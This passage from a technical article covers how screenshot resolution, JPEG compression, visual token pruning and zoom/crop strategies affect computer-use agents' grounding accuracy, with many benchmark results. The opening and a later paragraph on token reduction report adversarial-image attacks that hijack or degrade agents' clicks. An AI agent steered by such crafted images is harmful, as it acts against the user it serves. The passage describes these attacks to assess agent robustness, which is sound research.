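| Targeted | SeeClick | not tested | 76.3% |

Under the untargeted attack, UGround's accuracy was about 52% at high resolution and about 21% at low resolution. Desktop icons were the easiest to hijack. The targeted attack redirected UGround's clicks meant for these icons in 26% of cases at high resolution and 39% at low resolution.

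The untargeted attack required access to the weights of the model's image encoder, and the targeted attack required the weights of the whole model. Anyone can get these for an open-weight model, but not for Claude, GPT or Gemini. The success rates therefore show that low resolution made the tested models easier to steer, but they aren't estimates of how often a malicious web page would succeed against a commercial agent.

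### ScreenSpot-Pro and the crowded screen

On a large monitor, an ordinary button takes up a tiny share of the screenshot. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this problem. People with at least five years' experience in programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB took its 1,581 screenshots while working and marked one target in each. The researchers favoured screens larger than 1,920 by 1,080, turned off display scaling and included both monitors when there were two. According to *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ScreenSpot-Pro's screenshots go up to 5,120 by 2,880 pixels, while most of those in ScreenSpot-V2 are below 2,560 by 1,440.

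The average target in ScreenSpot-Pro covers 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in the original ScreenSpot, which used cropped images. If a harness shrinks screenshots from both benchmarks to 1,280 by 720 pixels, a square target of average area measures about 136 pixels on each side in ScreenSpot and 25 in ScreenSpot-Pro, slightly smaller than one of Claude's image patches.

The best early score was 18.9%, from OS-Atlas-7B, which found 28.1% of the text targets and 4.0% of the icons. GPT-4o scored 0.8%. By July 2026, *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, from Alibaba's MAI-UI Team (2026), reported 76.6% for the team's 27-billion-parameter model using the whole screenshot and 81.5% when the model could zoom in. The whole-screenshot score was the best among the about 27 models compared. Zooming in seems to fix about a fifth of that model's remaining errors, and more than two-fifths for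 ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro, which rose from 65.3% to 80.7%.

A large screen makes grounding harder in two ways that a single score can't separate. The screenshot loses detail when the model or the harness shrinks it, because each button ends up with fewer pixels. It is also more crowded, with more buttons and more that look like the right one. Shrinking a screenshot of a simple dialog box causes only the loss of detail. If a model gets a full-size screenshot of a packed 4K workspace, the only problem is crowding, because every button keeps its pixels but the model has to choose among hundreds of them.

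A test by Li, Meng and colleagues gives a hint of how much lost detail and crowding each matter. They cropped the screenshot around a model's first guess and had the model try again. UGround scored 16.5% on whole screenshots and 26.3% on crops of 1,280 by 1,280 pixels. It accepts images up to 1,344 by 1,344, so it should have received these crops at full resolution. Smaller crops removed more competing buttons without adding detail, and accuracy changed little, to 28.8% at 768 pixels and 27.0% at 512. This suggests that crowding within the 1,280-pixel crop was a minor problem for UGround. The comparison is imperfect because a smaller crop is more likely to miss the target entirely, and because going from the whole screen to the largest crop reduces both problems at once.

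*ComponentBench* (2026) has clearer evidence that crowding matters. It rates its tasks on several kinds of difficulty and compares the ratings with how often agents fail. The correlation between failure and the density of competing choices was 0.31 for agents that see only pixels and 0.10 for agents that use the accessibility tree, as one would expect if crowding mainly makes the target harder to find by eye. The need for precision was the best predictor of failure for both, at 0.41 and 0.30. The average pass rate fell from 83.0% on the easiest tasks to 49.5% on the hardest with pixels alone, and from 87.7% to 71.4% with the tree.

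Some errors on ScreenSpot-Pro come from unfamiliar icons rather than low resolution. Li, Meng and colleagues point out that professional programs use specialised icons, which rarely appear in the web data that most models learn from. If a model hasn't learned what a symbol in a circuit-design program means, a higher-resolution screenshot won't help the model find it.

### Scale, layout and position

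Models can miss a clearly visible button in some parts of the screen, so low resolution is not the only cause of failure. Two studies from 2026 varied the size, style or position of targets and found failures that a sharper screenshot would prevent only partly or not at all.

Wang and colleagues rendered 390 steps from archived web pages in four versions: unchanged, with a new visual style, at 70% browser zoom, and with smaller text. They tested their three models on instructions that identified the target either by name or by position, each with and without written reasoning. This gave 12 comparisons for each altered version.

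| Change to the page | Significant losses | Correct answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% browser zoom | 9 of 12 | 485 | 241 |
| New visual style | 1 of 12 | 378 | 320 |
| Smaller text | 0 of 12 | 267 | 233 |

Each model scored between 3 and 8 percentage points lower with the browser zoomed out. At 70% zoom, a button covers only about half as many pixels, and everything on the page also moves. Wang and colleagues saw models click where the target had been before the zoom, and concluded that the models had memorised typical positions at a fixed scale. Their experiment doesn't separate the effect of movement from the effect of smaller targets. To isolate the effect of fewer pixels, they would have had to shrink the finished screenshot, as Zhao and colleagues did.

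The result for smaller text is reassuring, but it covers only text that was still readable. The researchers reduced the font size by a fifth and never went below 11 pixels. Shrinking a 4K screenshot to a third of its width would reduce 11-pixel text to under 4 pixels.

A new visual style changed the outcome of about 15% of the models' attempts, nearly as many as the browser zoom did, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out. If a developer tests an agent on a single screenshot and a miss becomes a hit at a different resolution, the change may be due to this instability rather than an improvement.

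Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SCREENHAYSTACK*, isolated the effect of position by pasting icons into ten screenshots of 3,360 by 1,924 pixels and moving them across a 40-by-40 grid. With three types of icon, this produced 48,000 test images per model. The icon and the instruction stayed the same, so the image was equally sharp wherever the icon appeared.

All five open models had blind zones, areas where their accuracy dropped sharply. The zones differed between models: Qwen3-VL-32B had a weak band near the middle of the screen, while GTA1-7B was less reliable towards the right. Accuracy fell below 80% in 46% of the grid for Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 8% for the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, so a larger model wasn't necessarily better.

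The researchers then tested the effect of the zones on real tasks. On ScreenSpot-Pro, accuracy was on average 11.3 points lower for targets inside a model's blind zones than for targets outside them. That difference could have come from the kinds of button that tend to be there, so they also shifted whole screenshots, wrapping the part that moved off one edge around to the opposite edge. Moving targets into a blind zone lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and moving them out raised it by 8.1. Shifts that didn't move targets across a zone boundary changed accuracy by less than a point, so the shifting itself did not cause the larger changes.

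Uneven training data is a plausible cause of blind zones. When Li, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on artificial examples with no targets in one region of the screen, it scored 77.4% on a test that covered the whole screen. Adding examples in the missing region raised the score to 94.1%. The developers of most strong models keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot check whether similar gaps in training data explain those models' blind zones.

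Developers can often find the cause of a repeated miss by changing one thing at a time. Each test needs several similar examples because of the instability that Wang and colleagues found.

| Change | If the agent now succeeds, the likely cause was |
|---|---|
| Send the same screenshot with more pixels | Lost detail |
| Cover the neighbouring buttons but keep the target's size | Crowding |
| Scroll or move the window so that the target sits elsewhere | Position |
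| Name the target instead of describing where it is | Trouble with spatial relations |

Changing the browser zoom is a poor test because it simultaneously changes the target's size, its position and how much of the page is visible.

### Whole tasks at different resolutions

The results so far concern single clicks. In a full task, an agent can sometimes recover from a miss, but it also has many more chances to miss.

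*OSWorld* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, includes an early experiment with screenshots shrunk to different sizes. Agents that worked from screenshots alone generally did better at higher resolutions. The best agents of the time completed only about 12% of the tasks, so there were few successes to compare. The result is therefore weak evidence about today's agents, which complete about 80% of the tasks on a revised version of the benchmark.

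*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test run at UiPath, a company that sells office automation. Agents attempted the same 226 tasks at three screen sizes. Of these, 136 were simple tasks involving a single control, such as a date picker or a menu, and 90 were longer workflows in imitations of business software. The table shows success rates for three of the five agents.

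| Agent | Tasks | 1,024 × 768 | 1,920 × 1,080 | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | Simple | 89.0% | 73.5% | 37.5% |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | Simple | 91.2% | 84.6% | 35.3% |
| UiPath's agent with GPT-5 | Simple | 94.1% | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | Complex | 11.9% | 11.9% | 4.5% |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | Complex | 11.9% | 16.4% | 3.0% |
| UiPath's agent with GPT-5 | Complex | 17.9% | 28.4% | 11.9% |

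More pixels made the agents worse here, unlike in the OSWorld experiment, because Cristescu and colleagues changed the screen itself, while the OSWorld experiment changed only the screenshot. A 4K screen shows more of the interface at once, so each control takes up a smaller part of the screenshot. The screenshot must also be shrunk more to fit a model's size limit, as in the checkbox example.

Faulty coordinate conversion probably doesn't explain Claude's results, at least on the middle screen. Without conversion, its clicks there would have fallen about a quarter short of their targets, and it could hardly have completed 73.5% of the simple tasks. Cristescu and colleagues attribute the losses to more frequent errors in locating elements on a larger screen. Their data can't separate the effect of lost detail from that of crowding.

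On the complex tasks, however, two of the three agents did better on the 1,920 by 1,080 screen than on the smallest one, and UiPath's agent with GPT-5 gained more than 10 points. A larger screen shows more table rows or form fields without scrolling, which can outweigh the disadvantage of slightly smaller text.

No developer seems to have published a 2026 version of the OSWorld test, in which current commercial agents would perform whole tasks on the same screen while only the screenshot size changed.

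### How much of the remaining error is visual

Current models still make many visual mistakes, even when the image is clear. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photo aren't steaming. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Two AI models separately sorted all the wrong answers by cause, and attributed 73% and 72% of them to errors of visual perception.

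That share applies to this set of questions. More than half include an image, and the researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. The models received the original, uncropped images, and low resolution doesn't appear among the main causes of error. The most common errors were misjudging positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Reading text in images was among the models' weakest areas, although people found it one of the easiest. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions on seven kinds of visual task, also reports that models are consistently weak on things that people find easy to see.

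These results show that better screenshots can't prevent all of an agent's errors. A sharp image removes one source of misreads, but a model can still miscount the rows in a table or misjudge which label belongs to which field.

Extra reasoning doesn't make up for weak vision either. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into families of four similar versions and measured how often a model got a whole family right across repeated attempts. When they raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions.

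In Wang and colleagues' tests, GTA1 clicked less accurately under every condition when it wrote out its reasoning first, although doing so helped the other two models follow instructions such as "the button above X". An agent that reasons for longer may notice that the amounts on an invoice don't add up, but it still has to look at the invoice again at a higher resolution to find out which digit it misread.

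## File compression and visual token reduction

The harness saves each screenshot as an image file, usually compressed, and sends it to the model, which may then drop some of the visual tokens. Both steps are called compression, but the first reduces file size and the second reduces the model's computation. They also lose different details.

### Bytes and tokens

File compression shortens the upload by reducing the number of bytes, but it doesn't reduce the number of visual tokens, because the server decodes the file into pixels before dividing them into patches. A screenshot with given pixel dimensions uses the same number of tokens whether it is sent as a large PNG or a heavily compressed JPEG, so lowering the JPEG quality makes the image worse without saving tokens.

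| Step | Bytes to upload | Visual tokens the language model processes |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing | Fewer | Fewer |
| File compression | Fewer | The same |
| Token reduction | The same | Fewer |

Token reduction requires access to the model's internals, so developers can add it to an open-weight model they run themselves, but not to Claude, GPT or Gemini.

Anthropic accepts screenshots as PNG or JPEG and suggests compressing large ones to improve performance, but it doesn't recommend a quality setting.

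### What JPEG does to text

JPEG was designed for photographs. It works in five steps:

1. The encoder separates the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels. By default, most software then stores only one pair of colour values for every 2 by 2 pixels, which is called colour subsampling.
2. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values.
3. It describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from completely flat to very fine, with one number for the strength of each. This is the frequency transform.
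4. It divides each number by a step size and rounds the result, which is called quantization. Finer patterns and lower quality settings have larger steps, so more of the numbers round to zero and those patterns disappear.
5. It packs the remaining numbers into a file without further loss.

Colour subsampling harms thin coloured strokes. A pure red line one pixel wide on a white page shares its colour values with the white pixels beside it, so it turns a dull brownish red and its neighbours turn pink. The line is still visible because red is much darker than white and the brightness channel keeps its full resolution. But red text on a medium-dark grey background can be as bright as the background, in which case the letters exist only in the colour channels, at half the resolution in each direction.

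Quantization harms faint detail. Suppose a white settings page has a pale grey line one pixel wide, 20 levels darker than the page on a scale from 0 to 255. A block with this line in its fourth column needs seven wave patterns besides the flat one. With the JPEG standard's example table of step sizes, scaled in the usual way, the outcome depends on the quality setting:

- At quality 90, all seven patterns survive.
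- At quality 75, the default in Pillow, six survive.
- At quality 20, one survives, and the line becomes a soft ripple only about 4 levels above and below the average.

A black line in the same place keeps all seven patterns even at quality 20, although rounding errors leave grey smudges beside it. Ordinary black text therefore survives compression fairly well, but greyed-out labels, placeholder text and thin dividers disappear early as quality drops. Photographs degrade less because most of their blocks change gradually and need only a few coarse patterns.

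Shrinking a screenshot before JPEG compression makes the compression more harmful. If a harness reduces a 4K screenshot to 1,280 pixels wide, each 8-by-8-pixel JPEG block covers 24 by 24 pixels of the real screen. That area can hold two or three small characters, and compression errors from one spread to the others.

Models can mistake compression artefacts for real content. In tests on visual illusions, *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) found that JPEG compression left grey fringes where two colours met, and the model took the fringes for boundary lines. Colour subsampling also shifted average colours enough that a colour-sampling tool returned different codes for areas drawn in the same colour. An agent could make similar errors when a thin outline marks the selected item or a slight difference in shade separates an active button from a disabled one.

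### PNG, WebP and remote desktops

PNG is lossless, so it preserves every pixel exactly. It suits interfaces because it stores large areas of a single colour compactly, but it produces big files when the screen shows a photograph or video. WebP has a lossless mode, which usually gives smaller files than PNG, and a lossy mode, which always subsamples colour. Both modes use the same file extension, so a developer has to check which mode the harness uses.

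Remote desktops add a stage of compression that the harness may not control. Many send the screen as video with codecs such as H.264, which also split the image into blocks and round off fine patterns. Most subsample colour as well, although Microsoft's Remote Desktop has a mode that keeps it at full resolution. When a new window opens, the software often sends a coarse picture first and sharpens it over the next few moments. The PCoIP remote desktop protocol's term for this is "build to lossless".

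An agent that clicks and immediately takes a screenshot can capture the coarse version of the screen. Saving the screenshot as a PNG doesn't help, because the PNG preserves the blur. The problem arises when the harness captures the remote desktop's window on the user's own machine. If the harness runs on the remote machine, it captures the screen before the video codec compresses it.

Where that isn't possible, the harness can wait. Anthropic's sample code pauses for half a second after a click to let the application respond, but a fixed pause may be too short on a slow connection. A more reliable method is to capture the relevant area repeatedly until two captures match, with a time limit in case an animation keeps changing the area.

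### Experiments on JPEG quality

No published experiment seems to vary JPEG quality while a computer-use agent works. *AgentHijack* (2026) tests agents under common disturbances, and the visual ones it names are pop-ups, resolution changes, marks, subtitles and multiple open applications. Zhao and colleagues tested grounding models on blur and noise, but not JPEG compression. The nearest evidence comes from studies of models that answer questions about other kinds of images.

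*Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) compared JPEG images at a default setting and at qualities of 70, 80 and 90. The differences are barely visible to people, but they changed vision-language models' scores on perception tasks that use images with visual markers. When models had similar scores, compression alone could change their ranking. The paper recommends a standard quality setting or, ideally, lossless files. These tasks are probably closer to an agent's work than questions about an image's general content are, because clicking also depends on exact positions.

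*Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) set a separate distortion limit for each model, based on how much the model could detect, then compressed images from 14 kinds of question-answering task up to that limit. The answers of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash didn't change. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was poor at detecting JPEG damage, so its images were compressed enough to produce visible blocks and shifted colours, and on average 16% of its answers changed. A model can therefore fail to detect damage that changes its answers, so asking it whether an image looks clear is a weak safeguard.

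Older vision systems show the same general pattern. In *A Perspective on Deep Vision Performance with Standard Image and Video Codecs* (2024), models that label each pixel of a photograph largely kept their accuracy above quality 90, were clearly worse at 20 and failed completely at 3. Chen, Namboodiri and Padget found in *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression* (2023) that compression also reduced the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text.

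None of these studies measured whether a model could read an 11-pixel label or hit a small checkbox. The studies support a cautious default of PNG or lossless WebP. If upload time matters, JPEG at quality 90 or above without colour subsampling is a reasonable starting point. A developer can test the JPEG setting by sending the same screenshots in both lossless and JPEG formats and comparing the amounts the model reads and the coordinates it returns.

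### Dropping redundant patches

Much of a typical screenshot is blank, so token reduction passes fewer visual tokens to the language model, which processes them together with the instruction.

*ShowUI* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares each patch of a screenshot with its neighbours and groups those with nearly identical colours. An empty margin becomes one large group, while a patch containing an icon usually stays on its own. In two screenshots of 1,296 patches each, a Google search page produced 291 groups and a page full of text produced 986.

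They then tried two ways of using the groups. Merging replaces each group with a single averaged token, which no longer has a definite position. Selection drops a random share of the tokens in each group and keeps the rest in their original positions. On the original ScreenSpot benchmark, the model scored 70.8% without reduction, 42.3% with merging and 70.4% with selection. Selection removed about a third of the tokens and made training about 1.4 times faster.

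The 70.4% accuracy applies when the model drops tokens only during training and receives the full screenshot in use. Accuracy fell to 64.9% when the model also dropped tokens in use. The savings from ShowUI's method therefore come mainly during training.

*AQuaUI* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces visual tokens in existing models without extra training. The method divides the screenshot into large squares and measures how much the brightness varies within each. If the variation exceeds a threshold, the method splits the square into four and repeats the test, down to the size of a single patch. From each final square it keeps one token near the centre, with its original position, and discards the rest. A blank panel may keep only a single token, while a toolbar keeps nearly all of them.

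AQuaUI compares its method with ShowUI's on five grounding benchmarks. One of these, MMBench-GUI L2, covers six platforms, including Windows, Android and the web.

| Model | Method | Tokens removed | MMBench-GUI L2 | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | ShowUI's | 27.6% | 39.57% → 28.69% | −5.95 points | +0.31 s |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | AQuaUI | 26.8% | 39.90% → 32.80% | −3.29 points | +0.02 s |
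| Qwen3-VL-8B | AQuaUI | 29.7% | 84.31% → 83.28% | −0.48 points | −0.09 s |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | AQuaUI | 29.5% | 87.15% → 87.31% | −0.85 points | −0.23 s |

The starting scores for Qwen2-VL-7B differ slightly because the two methods ran on different software. Both methods made this older model slower, since choosing which tokens to drop took longer than processing them would have. On the larger Qwen3-VL models, AQuaUI saved time with little loss of accuracy.

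Accuracy losses are larger on crowded screens than on average. On ScreenSpot-Pro, AQuaUI reduced the accuracy of MAI-UI-8B from 64.5% to 59.1%, a loss of 5.4 points, compared with the model's average loss of 1.7 points across the five benchmarks.

Token reduction and resizing affect screen types differently. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, phone text held up best at low resolution. With AQuaUI, Qwen2-VL-7B lost 14.5 points on phone text but less than 2 on desktop or web text. Good results at low resolution therefore don't show that a model will tolerate token reduction.

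AQuaUI lowered the agent UI-Voyager's success rate on whole tasks from 70.7% to 68.1% in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks. Li, Zhu and colleagues also tested AQuaUI without its rule for keeping fine detail in areas that haven't changed since the previous screenshot, and the rate was 65.5%. Each difference is three tasks in a single run, so both could be due to chance.

### Why positions matter

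Removing the blank parts of a screenshot can make it harder for a model to locate things on the screen. Many vision-language models, including the Qwen family, encode position so that the interaction between two tokens depends on the distance between them. The model therefore has to infer a button's position from its distances to everything else.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Where and How to Prune*, illustrate this using an image with a rectangle on the right. A Qwen model located the rectangle correctly. When they removed all the background tokens, the model still recognised the rectangle but placed it in the upper left corner.

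*FocusUI* (Ouyang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by replacing each unbroken run of dropped tokens with a single marker at the position of the last one. It scores every patch for relevance to the instruction and keeps the highest-scoring ones. When it kept half of the tokens, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro was 42.3% with the markers and 29.2% without them.

Keeping 30% of the visual tokens lowered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version of FocusUI on ScreenSpot-Pro from 48.3% to 45.1% and cut the time per screenshot from 1.75 to 1.22 seconds. Methods designed for photographs did much worse at the same 30%. FastV, for example, drops the tokens that receive the least attention in the model's early layers, and it lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 26.1% to 4.8%.

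*Spatio-Temporal Token Pruning for Efficient High-Resolution GUI Agents* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents GUIPruner, a method that keeps the most important tokens from both the controls and the background, then fills the rest of its token budget from an even grid across the screen. On a set of recorded phone tasks, keeping 75% of the current screenshot's tokens reduced the share of correct steps from 69.5% to 67.7%, and keeping 45% reduced it to 61.7%.

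### Small warnings in blank areas

A short warning in an otherwise empty panel is a hard case for all of these methods. None of the papers tests this case directly, but the methods' rules indicate which warnings are at risk.

AQuaUI measures the variation in a square by multiplying its area by the variance of its grey levels. For text on a plain background, this is roughly the number of text pixels times the squared difference in grey level between the text and the background. AQuaUI splits the square when the result exceeds 1,000 times a setting, α. Li, Zhu and colleagues tried α values from 1 to 64.

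- **Black on white:** One fully black pixel contributes about 65,000, which is enough to split the square even at the highest setting. AQuaUI will keep the patch that contains it.
- **Pale grey on white:** A pixel 20 levels darker than the page contributes 400. At the lowest setting, three such pixels are enough, but at the highest it takes more than 160. A short, faint word can have fewer, and AQuaUI would then treat the panel as blank.
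- **Red on grey of equal brightness:** The grey levels don't vary at all, so AQuaUI discards most of the text at any setting, however large the letters are.

Colour subsampling in JPEG harms the same kind of red text. ShowUI's method compares full colours, so it should separate a red warning from the background. It could still group very faint text with the blank patches around it and randomly drop some of the text.

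FocusUI carries a different risk because it selects patches by their relevance to the instruction. Ouyang and colleagues trained its scoring with a weight of 80% on whether a patch overlaps the target and 20% on whether it stands out visually. If the instruction is "press Save", a nearby line reading "This will replace your existing backup" may score low, even in bold black type.

Grounding benchmarks can't detect this kind of loss, because an agent that presses Save without seeing the warning still gets full marks. One could test for it directly by showing the agent pairs of screens that are identical except for a warning, and measuring whether token reduction changes how often it stops.

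Token reduction also harms text more than other content. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) reports that moderate token reduction preserved most of the accuracy on two general image benchmarks but generally caused larger losses on one that requires reading text. It also shows that an attacker can exploit token reduction. Specially altered images lowered accuracy by an average of 9.6 points in models with token reduction and 5.4 points in the same models without it.

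### What the agent forgets

An agent usually sends the model earlier screenshots along with the current one. The earlier ones can be reduced much more before accuracy suffers. Li, Pan and colleagues applied FastV to a small model on recorded phone tasks. With all tokens kept, the model chose the right action in 70.4% of steps.

| Tokens kept | Reducing the current screenshot | Reducing only older screenshots |
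|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.1% | 70.0% |
| 30% | 60.8% | 69.6% |

Dropping tokens from the older screenshots at random worked slightly better than FastV. The model chose correctly in 68.4% of steps when it kept a random tenth of those tokens, compared with 64.5% when it had no older screenshots. Background patches were useful here too. Keeping only these patches worked better than keeping only text and controls, possibly because they show how windows and layouts have changed.

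GUIPruner shrinks past screenshots, reducing older ones more. With four past screenshots and a budget of 10% of their tokens, its formula reduces the most recent to 41% of its original width and the oldest to 18%. At 18%, the layout is still recognisable, but 11-pixel text is only 2 pixels high. Shrinking past screenshots this way and keeping 75% of the current one cut total computation to less than a third, but lowered the share of correct steps from 69.5% to 65.3%.

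Some of the saving is possible without losing any detail. The model's image encoder processes the same screenshot again at every step and produces the same result each time. When Li, Pan and colleagues stored and reused that result, encoding time per step fell from 212 to 70 milliseconds and accuracy stayed almost the same.

In these experiments, the agent predicts the next action in a recorded task, given at most four older screenshots. The experiments don't test whether the agent can recall an invoice number it saw 30 steps ago.

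Longer tasks force harnesses to remove whole screenshots. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that well under 100 screenshots fill a 200,000-token context window, the limit on what a model can take in at once. It recommended keeping the latest three screenshots and replacing older ones with the text "[Image omitted]", in batches of 25. It considered this sufficient for tasks of up to about 50 actions. For longer tasks, it advised having a model summarise the user's instructions, progress and any errors before the harness discards the history.

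Anthropic now advises against removing screenshots this way on its newest models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Removing a screenshot invalidates the reasoning the model produced after it, so the agent can lose its conclusions along with the image. Anthropic recommends smaller screenshots and summaries instead.

A summary can make a misreading permanent. If the summary contains the wrong amount from the receipt example and the harness has discarded the screenshot, the agent can no longer check the amount against the image. The agent will also lose track of a warning banner that appeared once at the start of a task unless the summary includes it.

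A harness can reduce both risks by saving the original screenshots to disk at full resolution and giving the agent a way to reopen them. It can also have the agent record important values and warnings as text, with the screenshot number, while the screen is still in view. The agent can then check each amount against the original image before it submits the expense form.

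## Cropping the screen and zooming in

By cropping a screenshot, a harness can send part of the screen with more pixels, but this leaves out the surrounding context. Zooming means capturing one region again at higher resolution, usually after the model has received an image of the whole screen.

### The same region at two resolutions

Suppose the checkbox in the settings window lies in a 640-by-360-pixel region of a 4K screen. The harness can show Claude this region as part of a full screenshot shrunk to 1,280 by 720, or as a crop at its original resolution.

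| | Inside the shrunken screenshot | As a separate crop |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the region | 213 × 120 px | 640 × 360 px |
| Width of the 16-pixel checkbox | 5.3 px | 16 px |
| Height of 11-pixel text | 3.7 px | 11 px |
| Visual tokens for the image | 1,196, of which about 33 cover the region | 299 |
| Share of the screen visible | 100% | 2.8% |

The crop shows the region with nine times as many pixels for a quarter of the tokens. Sending both images uses 1,495 tokens. The largest full screenshot that a high-resolution Claude model accepts uses 4,784 and still shows the checkbox only 10.7 pixels wide. The crop saves tokens only if it covers the right region, because it leaves out 97% of the screen.

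The harness can also enlarge the crop to 1,280 by 720, which makes the checkbox 32 pixels wide and raises the token count to 1,196. This spreads the checkbox over more patches, which can help a little, although it adds no detail. In *AdaGround*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026) enlarged the same crops to four times their area for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points on ScreenSpot-Pro, the benchmark of crowded professional screens, and didn't change significantly on the simpler screens of ScreenSpot-V2.

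### A zoom action the model calls itself

Claude's computer use tool includes a zoom action, which works as follows:

1. Claude looks at the full screenshot and names a region by two of its corners, such as (400, 240) and (613, 360).
2. The harness divides these numbers by the scale factor and captures that region of the real screen, about 640 by 360 pixels.
3. The harness scales the capture to fit within the usual screenshot size, keeps its proportions and returns it.
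4. Claude reads the zoomed image and chooses its next action.

In step 2, the harness has to capture the region from the real screen. Cropping and enlarging the shrunken screenshot would give Claude a bigger picture with the same detail missing. Zooming in also helps less with large regions, because the harness still has to shrink them. A region of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has to fit within 1,280 by 720, so the checkbox comes out 10.7 pixels wide.

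After a zoom, Claude still gives click coordinates relative to the full screenshot. It returns (500, 300) for the checkbox, and the harness clicks the real screen at (1500, 900). A harness that treats (500, 300) as a position inside the crop clicks at (1700, 1020), 200 pixels too far right and 120 too low. Zooming helps Claude read a region, but it still has to specify clicks in the coarser coordinates of the full screenshot.

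Zoom is on by default in the current version of the tool, and its definition adds about 410 tokens to a request. It was off by default in the previous version, so a developer who copies the old settings may leave Claude without it. The zoomed image is billed like any other, and Claude needs another model call to use what it shows. If Claude requests a zoom and a click in the same batch, it has planned the click before seeing the zoomed image.

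The main weakness is that Claude decides when to zoom. According to Anthropic, it zooms when asked about text or elements that it can't read at the normal size, such as line numbers or file names in a sidebar. If Claude doesn't zoom when expected, Anthropic advises asking about a specific element instead of the whole screen. But an agent told to turn on backups isn't asked about a specific element, and it may not zoom in on a checkbox whose tick has faded away, because the box simply looks empty. A developer can reduce this risk by instructing the agent to zoom in on every checkbox before and after changing it.

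### Cropping around a first guess

The harness can also zoom every time, without waiting for a request. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAI-UI Technical Report*, describe a fixed procedure with two passes for MAI-UI, Alibaba's family of agent models:

1. The model picks a point on the full screenshot.
2. The harness crops a window around that point, half as wide and half as high as the screenshot.
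3. The harness enlarges the crop to the screenshot's original size.
4. The model picks a more precise point on the crop.

The second pass raised MAI-UI's accuracy from 67.9% to 73.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro and from 47.1% to 49.2% on UI-Vision, a benchmark covering 83 desktop applications. For its successor, Qwen-UI-Agent, zooming raised the ScreenSpot-Pro score from 76.6% to the 81.5% reported in *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*. Zooming added about 5 points to each model on ScreenSpot-Pro, but switching to the newer model added more, since it scored higher without zooming than the older one did with it.

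In this procedure the model's final answer is a position inside the crop, so the harness needs a different conversion from the one for Claude's zoom:

position on the screen = corner of the crop + (position in the crop ÷ magnification)

Suppose the crop's top-left corner is at (1200, 720) on the real screen and the harness has doubled the crop's width and height. If the model returns (600, 360), the harness halves both numbers, adds the corner's coordinates and clicks at (1500, 900).

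A crop centered near the edge of the screen can extend past it. For example, a crop 640 pixels wide centered 100 pixels from the left edge would start at x = −220. The harness can slide the window inward to start at 0, but it must then use 0 in the conversion instead of −220, or the click will land 220 pixels too far left. *UI-Zoomer* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of handling the edge, using the model UI-Venus-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro. Sliding the window gave 61.8% accuracy, cutting it off at the edge 60.3%, and shrinking it 58.5%.

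### Searching in several rounds

*DiMo-GUI* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) crops the screen repeatedly. In each round, the model picks a point, and the harness crops a window around it with half the width and height of the current image. The search stops when two successive points are less than a sixth of the image's diagonal apart, or after seven rounds. On a 4K screen, three crops leave a region of 480 by 270 pixels.

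DiMo-GUI runs this search twice, once for text and once for icons, because models tend to pick text that matches the instruction even when the target is an icon. In one example, the instruction contained the word "edit" and the model chose a label reading "Edit" instead of the icon beside it. When told not to choose text, it found the icon, using the label as a clue. After both searches, the model sees the two candidates with the full screenshot and chooses between them.

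The whole method raised the accuracy of OS-Atlas-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro from 18.9% to 49.7%. The repeated crops alone brought it to 45.7%. Wu and colleagues also varied the maximum number of rounds:

| Maximum rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 18.7% | 40.2% | 46.7% | 48.8% | 48.9% |

The algorithm uses the whole screenshot in the first round, so a limit of two rounds means one crop. The first crop added 21.5 points, and the fourth added 0.1.

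RegionFocus, another method from 2025, starts searching only when the agent's action appears to have failed. The model proposes a new point to focus on, the harness crops several regions of different shapes around it, and the model suggests an action for each. The harness then marks the suggestions on the full screenshot and the model picks one. Tang and colleagues list a ScreenSpot-Pro score of 32.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with RegionFocus and 27.6% without it. Waiting for a failure saves computation on easy steps, but it doesn't prevent the harm from a wrong click on a button such as Pay or Delete.

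### Zooming only when it is likely to help

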